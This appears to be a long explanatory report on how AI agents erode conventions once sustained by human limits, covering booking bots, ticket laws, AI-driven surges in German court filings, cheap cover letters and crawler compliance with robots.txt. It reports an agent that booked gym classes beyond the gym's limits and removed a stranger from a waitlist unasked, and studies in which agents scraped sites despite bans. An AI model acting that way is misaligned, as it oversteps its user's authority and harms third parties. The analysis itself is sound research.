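Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. This suggests that investors' savings came from automation in general and not from the last stages of the speed race, though the fall may have slowed only because costs were already low. Aquilina and colleagues argue that exchanges could keep the benefits and eliminate the races with a different design, such as auctions that process orders in frequent batches.

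The 17% figure compares today's market with a hypothetical one that has the same technology but no races. It does not measure whether investors would be better off with human market makers, though they probably would not be. In terms of the argument for erosion, agents removed a human limit, some of their owners profited, and no replacement rule arrived in time. Investors stayed anyway, but human intermediaries left because they could no longer compete.

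### Tables, tickets and campsites

Booking systems also use first-come-first-served rules, but their prices usually stay fixed, and the losers are much more likely to be people than they are in trading. A market maker that keeps losing races can raise its markup, but a park that charges a set fee for a campsite can't use price to protect slower campers, and a family that loses the race gets no campsite.

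Competition for campsites was intense before language-model agents arrived. *Canadian Campground Reservation System Faces Criticism* (Woodall's Campground Magazine, 2026) describes Canadians logging in to their accounts on a January morning and watching online countdowns until the national parks open their bookings for the year. Many then wait a long time in an online queue. Keiwan Wind, who teaches information systems at McMaster University, doubts that such systems were ever entirely fair. He says in an interview for *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026) that they favour people with flexible schedules, fast internet and the skill to use it, who can be at a screen at exactly the right moment.

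The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, tested in 2026 whether an AI agent could do this waiting for its user. Isaacs reports that the newspaper found it remarkably easy to get a sought-after booking as soon as it became available. Wind thinks the test is important because it shows how much less skill people now need to get a booking bot. They used to have to write one or pay a programmer, and can now increasingly get one by describing the task to an AI. Wind adds that one newspaper's success doesn't show that many people are doing the same.

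It is hard for outsiders to tell whether people or software booked a restaurant's tables. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, tried to book a table at Julius' Castle, a San Francisco restaurant, at noon on the day it released its reservations. Every slot he chose showed as taken, and a month's tables were gone within about 90 seconds. He doubted that people clicking and typing had booked them all. He may be right, but a few thousand people waiting for noon could have taken the tables almost as fast. Only the booking platform has a record of the failed attempts and how quickly each one came, equivalent to the London messages.

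Software can act faster than people when reservations are released, and it can also watch for cancellations day and night. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the booking platform Resy banned an entrepreneur in August 2026 because his AI agent was looking for a table at a New York steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day". A Taiwanese news report, *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026), describes the ban as a temporary suspension and puts the rate at about 200 requests an hour. At that rate, which is one request every 18 seconds, a person could keep up for a few minutes, but the agent could continue all day because it didn't need to sleep or do anything else.

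*'Tis the season to reserve your campsite* (Folsom, 2026) describes Campsite Ranger, a website that a man in Colorado set up to alert campers when someone cancels. If campers still have to make the booking themselves, those who receive the same alert compete at human speed. The alerts also make a cancelled campsite less likely to stand empty. This milder form of automated watching seems closer to the assistant who waits on hold than to the bot that holds a thousand places, although campers who have never heard of the service will find fewer cancellations by chance.

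Agents can also cause problems by booking tables that their users don't end up wanting. Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings are the most likely to be canceled and the most likely to contain errors, such as a table for five when only two people are coming. Barmann, who repeats her remarks from the food site Grub Street, gives no figures to support them. Her remark about cancellations fits the case of the agent that books ten tables and cancels nine, but a booking for the wrong number of people is a mistake that doesn't benefit the user.

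Some restaurants have gone back to taking reservations by telephone, but this doesn't keep out AI agents that can make calls. Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from eleven each morning to take reservations. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss took a call from a realistic voice that seemed slightly off, around the time Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. When he asked whether it was a bot, it confirmed that it was "an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) also reports that British restaurants are struggling with automated requests, but neither account gives the number of such requests.

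### Laws and site rules against bots

Ticket sellers faced this problem long before restaurants did. In 2016 the US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, which prohibits getting round the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce a posted purchase limit or the order in which people buy. It also prohibits reselling tickets if the reseller knew, or should have known, that they were bought this way. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Despite its name, it also applies to people who get round the controls by hand.

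The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the law in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed it. Three ticket brokers in New York agreed to penalties of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, accusing it of using thousands of accounts to evade purchase limits. According to the complaint, the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, although each customer could buy only six. A month later the FTC sued the ticket seller Ticketmaster and its parent company, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and had profited from the resales. If this is true, the limits failed partly because the company in charge of enforcing them made money when brokers broke them.

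These cases involve breaking a rule rather than exploiting a convention. A six-ticket limit makes explicit a restriction that used to come from having to buy at a shop counter, where a person who wanted 273 tickets would have had to come back dozens of times. However, the law does not restrict a buyer who stays within the limit and is faster than everyone else. An agent that buys six tickets in its user's name the instant they go on sale, without bypassing any barrier, seems to comply with the BOTS Act, but it still has an advantage that would disappear if everyone had the same agent.

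New York passed a law in 2024 to stop outside services from selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement. The law was aimed mainly at resellers, who book tables they don't want and sell them to people who do. An agent that books dinner for its own user isn't reselling the table. Jackson's article is about whether the new reservation apps are legal.

Booking sites can go further than the law by changing their own terms. Resy has banned bots outright, according to Faisal. Marsh (2026) reported in *BC Parks updates day-use reservation system to prevent bots* that British Columbia's park service changed its system for day visits in September 2026 to reduce interference from bots. Once a site bans bots, using an agent there breaks a stated rule, even if the agent behaves as it did before the ban.

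Wind expects detection to lead to an arms race, because agents can vary their timing and spread their activity over many accounts. He also thinks detecting a bot doesn't settle whether it is doing anything wrong. He sees nothing wrong with an agent that helps one person use a website, but he objects to a network of agents that poses as hundreds of people to buy in bulk for one company. People in a physical queue would see and object to someone holding 200 places for a reseller, but online customers see only that the tickets are gone.

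### The gym waiting list

In an Australian case that the broadcaster ABC reported on 10 August 2026, a user gave the job of booking his gym classes to an AI agent. The user, whom ABC calls Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products and was tired of booking the classes himself. He had set up the agent with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and Anthropic's Claude model. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and did so. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives a full account.

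Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the first person on the list to test what it could do, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to undo this, but it could not. The person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody seems to have told them what had happened. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the company that makes the booking software.

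The agent booked further ahead than the gym allowed, which the software failed to prevent. This resembles the broker with 49 accounts, except that Andrew hadn't asked for it. Cancelling a stranger's place is worse than exploiting a convention, because the stranger had a claim to that particular place. Taking it would have been wrong even if every other member had been doing the same.

Human limits help explain why the flaw had done no known harm before. Few gym members have the skill to look for weaknesses in booking software, and fewer would spend an evening on it to get into a class. The gym was relying on this without knowing it, much as the courts relied on the trouble of visiting records offices. Bill Simpson-Young, who runs the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, told ABC that the internet runs on software with flaws, and that this arrangement breaks down when capable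 agents can work at scale and speed.

People disagree about how much Andrew is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had pointed the agent toward the flaw by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. The Next Web replies that the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked. However, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the removal after the request, and ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, treats it as an unintended way of achieving what the user had requested. If The Next Web is right, the agent harmed a stranger when its user hadn't even given it a reason to. If Axios is right, the agent chose a harmful way to carry out a request, when a person would probably have replied that waiting lists don't work like that.

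The technology writer Graham Barlow blamed the gym's software for being so easy to break, but he also wrote that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". He now tells his own agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. It is also unclear who is legally responsible. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Liability could instead fall on the user, the developers of the agent or the model, or the operator of the faulty system.

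### How many people use booking agents

Agents were making only a small share of everyday bookings in autumn 2026, judging by figures that companies gave at the time. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, fewer than two in every million of the 320 million rides and deliveries Uber handled that week. The head of DoorDash, another delivery company, said that agents had brought it perhaps several hundred orders in total. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its head described the number that come through agents as "very non-material".

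One explanation is that these tasks were already easy. Uber's chief executive said the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food, which leaves an agent little time to save. Airbnb's chief executive said 80% of travellers enjoy researching their trips. Some people also don't trust an agent with their credit card. The products were also new, since Meta's Muse and OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, had launched only in September.

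The low numbers may also be partly due to websites blocking agents. *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report by The Verge that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets and that Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data. A site's completed bookings don't include those that users wanted an agent to make but the site blocked. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are also developing their own AI tools, which gives them a reason to play down other companies' tools. But their figures are so low that these factors probably don't hide widespread use of agents on their services.

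Rides and takeaway meals are a poor guide to scarce bookings, though. Uber can usually find another driver, so an agent that orders a ride doesn't deprive anyone else of one. The 50-second argument also fails for a restaurant that is fully booked within 90 seconds, or for a table that becomes free at four in the morning.

When places are scarce, a small share of users with agents can substantially reduce everyone else's chances. Suppose 5,000 people want 600 tables that a restaurant releases at noon. If they all book by hand and each takes one table, each has a 12% chance. Now suppose that 150 of them (3%) have agents that get in first. If each agent takes one table, its user is certain to get one, and everyone else's chance falls to about 9%. If each agent takes four tables, which nobody could easily do by hand in the same few seconds, the agents take all 600 and the other 4,850 people get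 nothing.

At the rate Uber reported, almost certainly none of those 5,000 people would be using an agent. The outcome therefore depends on whether people use agents far more often for scarce bookings than for rides. They have a much stronger reason to use them for scarce bookings, and Wind expects that once some people gain an advantage, others will feel they have to follow. But he told Isaacs there is not yet good evidence of how widely agents are used to book campsites, swimming lessons or summer camps.

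## Persistence and the public services that effort used to ration

A restaurant has a fixed number of tables, so an agent that books one takes it from somebody else. Most public services, such as tax offices, benefits agencies and courts, have no fixed number of places and owe an answer to everyone who applies. They can cope because most people who could apply don't, and most of those they turn down don't pursue the matter.

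### How effort rations a service

Economists often assume that people apply for something when they expect to gain more than applying will cost them. If p is the chance of success, B the value of a successful claim and c the cost in time, money and annoyance, a person files when

p × B > c.

Schmitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and public services. They acknowledge that few individuals make this calculation, because stigma and confusion also influence them, but the rule often describes a whole population well.

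Suppose that 10,000 households could each claim a £200 refund and that each has a 20% chance of getting it, so a claim is worth £40 on average. The cost of filing is spread evenly across households, from nothing for someone who knows the rules and has the papers to hand to £200 for someone who would have to take a day off work. Only the 2,000 households with costs below £40 will file. If an agent cuts every household's cost to a fifth of what it was, the highest cost falls to £40 and practically all 10,000 will file.

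| Highest cost of filing | Households that file | Successful claims | Total refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 2,000 | 400 | £80,000 |
| £100 | 4,000 | 800 | £160,000 |
| £40 | 10,000 | 2,000 | £400,000 |

An office with enough staff for 2,500 claims a year could easily handle the claims in the first row. With the number in the last row, it would fall another 7,500 claims behind every year. It would also have to pay five times as much in refunds, though no household would have gained a new right.

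In the table, each household makes one attempt. If refusals were purely a matter of luck, a second attempt would also be worth £40, but many people are too discouraged to make one, and agents don't get discouraged. If every household kept trying until it succeeded, households would need five attempts on average and the office would receive 50,000 claims. Real offices don't decide by lottery, so an identical second claim will usually fail too. But many offer a review, then an objection, then an appeal, and each stage can handle only a fraction of the people who lost at the previous one.

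### Whom an ordeal keeps out

All the households in this example have equally good claims, so effort selects the ones that find filing easy. Some economists have argued that effort can instead select the people in need. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) considered a government that wants to help the needy but can't observe need directly, so better-off people can pose as poor. One solution is what they called an ordeal, a burden on applicants that benefits nobody. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units deters the second applicant but leaves the first with a gain of 89. They suggested that the demeaning tests and tedious procedures of many welfare programmes may sort applicants in this way.

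The needy applicant still loses 11, but a government with fewer impostors to pay can afford to give more to everyone else. Nichols and Zeckhauser give a related example with two workers, one earning twice as much per hour as the other. Limiting recipients' earnings makes posing as poor less attractive to the better-paid worker. The government can then raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the low-paid worker better off despite the limit.

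Sorting works better when the ordeal is also harder on impostors than on the needy, and Nichols and Zeckhauser make this a condition in their conclusion. In one case they discuss, Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay for a little girl's treatment only if she stayed in hospital. She wanted to go home, and President Reagan waived the rule for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the rule might still be efficient on average, because most seriously ill patients prefer to be in hospital and so lose nothing by it.

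A field experiment in Indonesia supports the theory. Roving Bandit (2012), a blog, summarises the results of Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, who compared villages where officials visited households to assess them for a benefit with villages where people had to travel to an office to apply. Where people had to apply, recipients were poorer, consuming 13% less per person, and the poorest households were twice as likely to receive the benefit.

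Research on administrative burden, the friction of dealing with government, often finds the opposite. Schmitz and colleagues cite Peeters and Widlak's finding that this friction disproportionately deters poorer people, people with few digital skills and other vulnerable people. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of effort. An hour's journey costs a well-paid person more than a poor one, at least in lost earnings. A long form is harder for someone who is ill, reads poorly or doesn't speak the language. If filling in the form is as bad as losing 120 for the needy applicant and 5 for the better-off one, the needy applicant gives up and the better-off one gets the payment.

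AI tools reduce the burden of forms much more than the burden of journeys. If they cut the form's burden to a fifth, it falls to 24 and 1 for these two applicants, and the needy one can finally apply. But if the paperwork was a useful ordeal with a burden of 11 for everyone, that burden falls to 2.2, which no longer deters the applicant who would gain 10. The government could restore the deterrent by making the paperwork five times as demanding, but someone without an AI tool would then face a burden of 55, enough to deter a person who would gain 50.

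### Surges in 84 public services

Schmitz and colleagues call a surge in requests agentic flooding if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. The surge can be in the number of requests or in their complexity. They looked for cases in 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. Language models searched the web for candidate services and collected evidence on each one, and a person reviewed the results. A case had to meet three criteria:

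- there was a plausible and specific way in which AI could make the service cheaper to use;
- official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation, since rising numbers alone were not enough;
- a government source, or a reputable outside one such as an established newspaper, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 of the 2,288 candidates met all three criteria, and these came from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials named AI as a cause in 69% of these cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 31%. The largest group, 19 cases, concerned courts and legal services. Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases, more complex in 90%, and both in half.

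In 87% of cases, the mechanism was legally sophisticated text that took little effort to produce. Most of the services accept free text, often of any length, and some filings in German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The most serious cases included court claims and objections to property valuations for tax. A successful filing there is worth money to the filer or obliges the authority to do a lot of work, and only the difficulty of filing had kept the numbers down. The effects so far have been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for larger budgets, but less strain than mass comment campaigns have caused.

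Officials in many places blame AI for these surges, which is some evidence that it is a cause. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if it weren't, all of these officials would have to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, and a new technology is a convenient explanation for a backlog that also has older causes. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The dataset therefore can't show how much of any surge AI caused, or how common such surges are.

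The evidence probably also misses cases. A judge notices a 40-page letter that cites invented rulings, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or a program completed it. This may partly explain why so much of the evidence concerns generated text and so little concerns agents that navigate services alone. Schmitz and colleagues also use the word "agentic" loosely, counting ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

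### German social courts and British housing complaints

Germany's social courts, which review decisions about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are designed to be easy to use. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026), cases rarely cost the claimant anything and nobody needs a lawyer. Claimants can bring an ordinary suit or, if they can't wait, an urgent application for a provisional ruling. The newspaper cites a survey by a German judges' journal that found suits rose 10% and urgent applications rose 47% in 2025.

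Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in caseload at some of these courts. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (June 2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung, gives the same percentage for North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, but only for urgent applications. Ordinary suits there rose by 9.3%, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The Sozialgericht Duisburg, a court in the same state, publishes more detail in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

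| New cases | Earlier high | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits, North Rhine-Westphalia | 89,384 (2018) | 60,671 | 66,308 |
| All cases, Duisburg | 13,812 (2018) | 9,570 | 10,850 |
| Urgent applications, Duisburg | 861 (2021 and 2022) | 705 | 1,080 |
| Urgent applications about basic income support, Duisburg | 1,273 (2016) | 503 | 728 |

The increases look less dramatic over a longer period. The courts had more suits in 2018 than in 2025, and Duisburg had far more urgent applications about basic income support in 2016, before people had chatbots to write them. The percentage rise is large partly because it compares 2025 with an unusually quiet year.

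Even so, the Duisburg court has good reason to think AI played a large part. Urgent applications began rising abruptly in the second half of 2025, and many came from people without lawyers, who increasingly use free AI tools to write to the court. The court says some do so because of language barriers and others because specialist lawyers are scarce. The filings are often extremely long, and some rely on laws or rulings that the AI invented.

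The same report also mentions another cause, a change in how a regional authority approved helpers for disabled children in nurseries. Many disputes over social assistance followed that change and concerned such helpers, and most of these were urgent applications.

The rise continued in 2026. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports that urgent applications in disputes with job centres, which pay basic income support, were 125% higher from January to July than in the same months of 2025. Suits rose by 19%, and objections, the stage before a suit, by 31%. The figures come from an expert study, publicised by welfare and lawyers' groups, in which growing hardship among people on low incomes is given as one possible explanation. Hardship and AI may well combine to increase filings, since someone about to lose their home has a strong reason to file, and AI now makes filing easy.

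*Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, blamed AI for the massive increase in urgent applications and warned that it could block the courts. In Duisburg, judges made 387 rulings on urgent applications in 2025, up from 246 the year before, but the extra work had not yet caused long delays. The average suit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 in 2024, and the backlog grew by only 4.4%. In Gelsenkirchen, in the same state, urgent applications took about 0.8 months, almost the same as before (Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen, *Pressemappe 2026*, 2026). When members of the German parliament asked about AI-written filings in other branches of the judiciary, the government replied that it had no concrete findings of a current increase (Bundestag, 2026).

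Complaints about social housing in England rose much more sharply than any of these German figures. The Housing Ombudsman, who rules on disputes between tenants and landlords, investigated 1,111 complaints in the year to March 2020 and 6,380 in the year to March 2025, according to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*. The ombudsman, Richard Blakeway, said repairs were the biggest single cause. His office upheld roughly 85% of the cases it investigated in 2024–25, according to Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year*. Complaints were still rising in April 2026, when the Housing Ombudsman (2026) raised the annual fee that landlords pay from £8.03 to £9.64.

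Some of these tenants may have used a chatbot to write their complaints, but they had damp walls and broken boilers to complain about. If officials had attributed this rise to AI, it might have met all three of Schmitz and colleagues' criteria, which is a reason to treat the attributions in their dataset with some caution.

### Whether persistent filers exploit anything

Schmitz and colleagues describe most of their cases as ordinary people acting in good faith, and many such people have a valid claim. Sell reports that about a third of the lawsuits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. About half of the successful objections resulted from an error or omission by the authority. If the claimant gives up in such a case, the error stands. Job centres avoided correcting some of their own mistakes because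 objecting took effort, and a claimant who uses a chatbot to get a mistake corrected takes nothing that belongs to anyone else.

These success rates don't show that the additional claims are equally good. The courts don't record which filings people wrote with AI, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for them. In Saxony, claimants withdrew 5,643 of the suits that ended without a ruling in 2025, while the authorities conceded 1,403, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. Many of the withdrawn suits were probably weak, but many also began before the surge, because suits often take more than a year. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved German claimants' chances.

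The first argument for calling it exploitation is that governments often budget on the assumption that many eligible people won't claim. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If the refund budget in the earlier example stays fixed at £80,000, each refund shrinks as more households succeed. If filing took a fifth of the effort it used to, about 4,470 households would file, and each successful one would get about £89 instead of £200. The office would have more than twice as many claims to process. The households as a group would gain nothing, because they would share the same £80,000 and spend the same total effort to get it, and the original 2,000 would be worse off.

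This still isn't exploitation of a convention. The first 400 successful households got £200 each only because thousands of others hadn't claimed what the rules offered them, but those others had never agreed not to claim. Taxpayers benefited most from the unclaimed refunds, saving £320,000. A government that can't afford to pay everyone who is eligible can change the rules openly. If it relies on difficult forms instead, it can promise more than it intends to pay.

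Filing an urgent application for a case that could wait is a better candidate, and closely fits the definition of exploiting a convention. By law, urgent applications have to remain the exception, and applicants must show that their case can't wait. In Duisburg an urgent application takes 1.65 months on average, about a year less than a suit. Someone whose case could wait may therefore get a judge's attention much sooner by filing one, but only because most people in that position bring an ordinary suit. If all of them asked for urgent treatment, the fast procedure would be as slow as the ordinary one. Judges also have to deal with urgent applications first, so the people who wait their turn wait longer.

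Many people who use chatbots to apply to the courts gain nothing. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung reports that chatbots sometimes advise people to make an urgent court application before they have applied to the job centre for the benefit, or fail to mention that they must first register as unemployed. Some claimants submit the chatbot's text without reading it and overlook the judge's requests for documents. This takes up the court's time, and the claimants may lose money they were entitled to. The association also thinks chatbots can help people who struggle to describe their circumstances in German, and it would like the courts to offer a simple, assisted way to file online. Germany's state justice ministers were instead considering a fee in November 2026, according to taz.

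A few filers do act in bad faith. Schmitz and colleagues mention attempts to get disability benefits in Brazil with AI-generated medical certificates. This is fraud, and it would be wrong however many other people claimed. They also found organised campaigns that sent masses of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voters' registrations. Each filing may be lawful, and an official has to deal with it. A campaign meant to tie up an agency is closer to sabotage than to free-riding, because it doesn't depend on other people's restraint.

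### Cover letters that became cheap to write

Effort can also provide information. An employer who receives a carefully written application learns that the applicant wanted the job enough to spend an hour on it, and is perhaps good at this kind of work. Economists call this a costly signal. It resembles Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeal because it separates good applicants from weak ones only if the good ones find the application easier to write or have more to gain.

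*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened when writing a cover letter came to take almost no effort. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers couldn't tell who had used it. The study used data on 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs, and measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job advertisement.

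Workers who used the tool sent much more closely tailored letters. Those who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters gained less from the effort. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site.

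Here a convention loses its value although nobody breaks a rule. A worker who has a program write the letter gains only while employers still take a tailored letter as a sign of effort, and the gain disappears when everyone does it. Even at the start, access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by only about 5%, and Cui and colleagues say this estimate is not robust. In the first five months, they found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed.

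Total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same website to estimate how employers chose workers before language models were common. A letter tailored one standard deviation better than another helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without letters. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more, mainly because able workers tended to charge more and could no longer show why. The simulation overstates what has happened so far, since Cui and colleagues found that letters had lost only about half of their connection with employers' replies.

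Reputation scores may not fill the gap. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to reveal. Workers who have just joined the site also have no past work there to score, and Cui and colleagues warn that relying on these scores may favour established workers over them.

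## Restraint on the open web and in volunteer software projects

Website owners choose to publish their sites, and volunteer programmers choose to read suggestions from strangers, partly because most visitors and contributors show some restraint. Unlike a court, which has to deal with every case people bring to it, they can stop at any time. This makes free-riding, and people's reactions to it, easier to see here than in public services.

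### What robots.txt can and cannot do

In 1993 an MIT student wrote the first known web crawler, a program that visits pages by following links, to measure how fast the web was growing. Other crawlers followed, and some caused problems. In 1994 developers created robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers may and may not visit. The owner can write rules for all crawlers or for specific ones by name. Many owners also specify a crawl delay, the number of seconds a program should wait between pages, which brings its pace closer to that of a human reader.

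A robots.txt file isn't legally binding and works only if a crawler's operator chooses to respect it (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*). It also identifies crawlers by the names they give themselves, so a crawler can get round a ban by using another name. Obeying the file means giving up pages that the operator may want, so obedience is a cooperative norm of the kind Bicchieri describes, not a coordination convention like driving on the right.

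Search engines had a good reason to keep the norm, because they needed to copy sites' pages into their indexes, and the sites needed the readers that search engines sent back. Crawlers have always worked faster than people, but this exchange depended on a human limit. People had to visit a page to learn what was on it, and would then see the advertisements or donation appeals that paid for it.

AI-written answers make many of those visits unnecessary. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study in which the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and in 8% of searches with one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source cited in it 1% of the time. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the questions that produce a summary may need less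 reading anyway. But site owners have less reason to welcome a crawler if it brings them few readers.

### How far crawlers and agents comply

In a controlled test in early 2025, Kim and colleagues put four versions of robots.txt on a busy Duke University site for two weeks each. The first, a baseline, restricted almost nothing. In the second, they asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. In the third, they allowed most bots into only one section, and in the fourth, they asked most bots to stay out altogether. The university wanted eight bots, including those of Google and Bing, exempted from the two strictest versions, which suggests that it still valued the old exchange.

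The table shows the share of each bot's behaviour that complied. Under the total ban, a bot scored 100% if it requested only robots.txt.

| Bot | Use | 30-second wait | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | collects training data | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | collects training data | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | collects training data | 40% | 0% | 3% |
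| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | fetches pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Average of all bots | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Bots complied least when complying would have burdened their operators most. Even the 62% figure overstates compliance, since many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. But the averages give more weight to bots that made more requests, so a few very active bots can lower them substantially. Some of the requests may also have come from impostors using a well-known bot's name.

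The table covers both training crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and AI search agents, which fetch a page because a user has just asked a question. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested search agents in autumn 2026 on their own websites, where they could see every request. Of the programs that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers, only Anthropic's requested robots.txt. The result for xAI is less certain because its program presents itself as an ordinary browser, so the researchers could not have recognised a request for the file as coming from it. The sites also banned nothing, so the test could not show whether a program would obey a ban, though one that never reads robots.txt is unlikely to.

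OpenAI says the rules in robots.txt "may not apply" to these visits because a person starts each one. This argument has some merit, since someone who asks ChatGPT about a page is more like a reader with a browser than like a company copying the whole site. However, Chen and colleagues found that all three companies keep a copy of the page and use it to answer other people's questions, which a reader with a browser doesn't do. OpenAI also seems to have changed its position. At the time of the Duke test, it had promised that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt, and the bot obeyed the total ban perfectly.

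TollBit has published figures from a wider range of sites. It sells publishers a way to charge AI firms for access, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Its *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, up from about 3%. By the last quarter of the year the share was 30%, according to Digiday. The share could rise without any change in the bots' behavior, because more of their requests will break a ban if more sites ban them. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that were off limits. That figure counts fetchers in one region and leaves out training crawlers, so it isn't evidence of an improvement.

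Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested in *ScrapeBench* whether language-model agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated collection of their content. They examined 1,895 popular English-language websites and found that 1,626 prohibit it. They then told six agents, built on models from early 2026, to scrape each site's landing page. When a site prohibited scraping, five of the agents almost never held back, and the sixth, Grok, held back 11% of the time.

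Most of these bans are hard for software to detect. Only 602 of the sites had one in robots.txt, while the other 1,024 had it only in their terms of service. When Imperial and colleagues gave the agents links to both documents, most agents opened them and usually scraped the site anyway. The reason agents gave most often was that robots.txt allowed the visit, and they had disregarded the terms. When the instructions included the full text of both documents, the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents complied more than 70% of the time, which suggests that carelessness explains the violations better than intent to break the rules.

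Imperial and colleagues gave people a similar task, with a button they could press to scrape a site. With no legal reminder, people left alone 49% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also 39% of those that allowed it. They were generally cautious and only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, but their caution still protected sites in a way that the agents' behaviour did not. The harm in the test was trivial, since anyone with a browser can open a landing page, and violating a site's terms breaks a written rule regardless of what others do. The free-riding is in the larger pattern, where an AI company uses pages that others pay to write and host, and sends few readers back.

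### What the visits cost

AI visits were still a small part of web traffic at the end of 2025, but they were growing quickly. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* cites TollBit's count of one AI visit for every 31 human visits, up from one for every 200 at the start of the year. Crawling for training data fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters, while visits by bots that retrieve pages for AI answers rose by about 33%. Chen and colleagues note that visits triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites.

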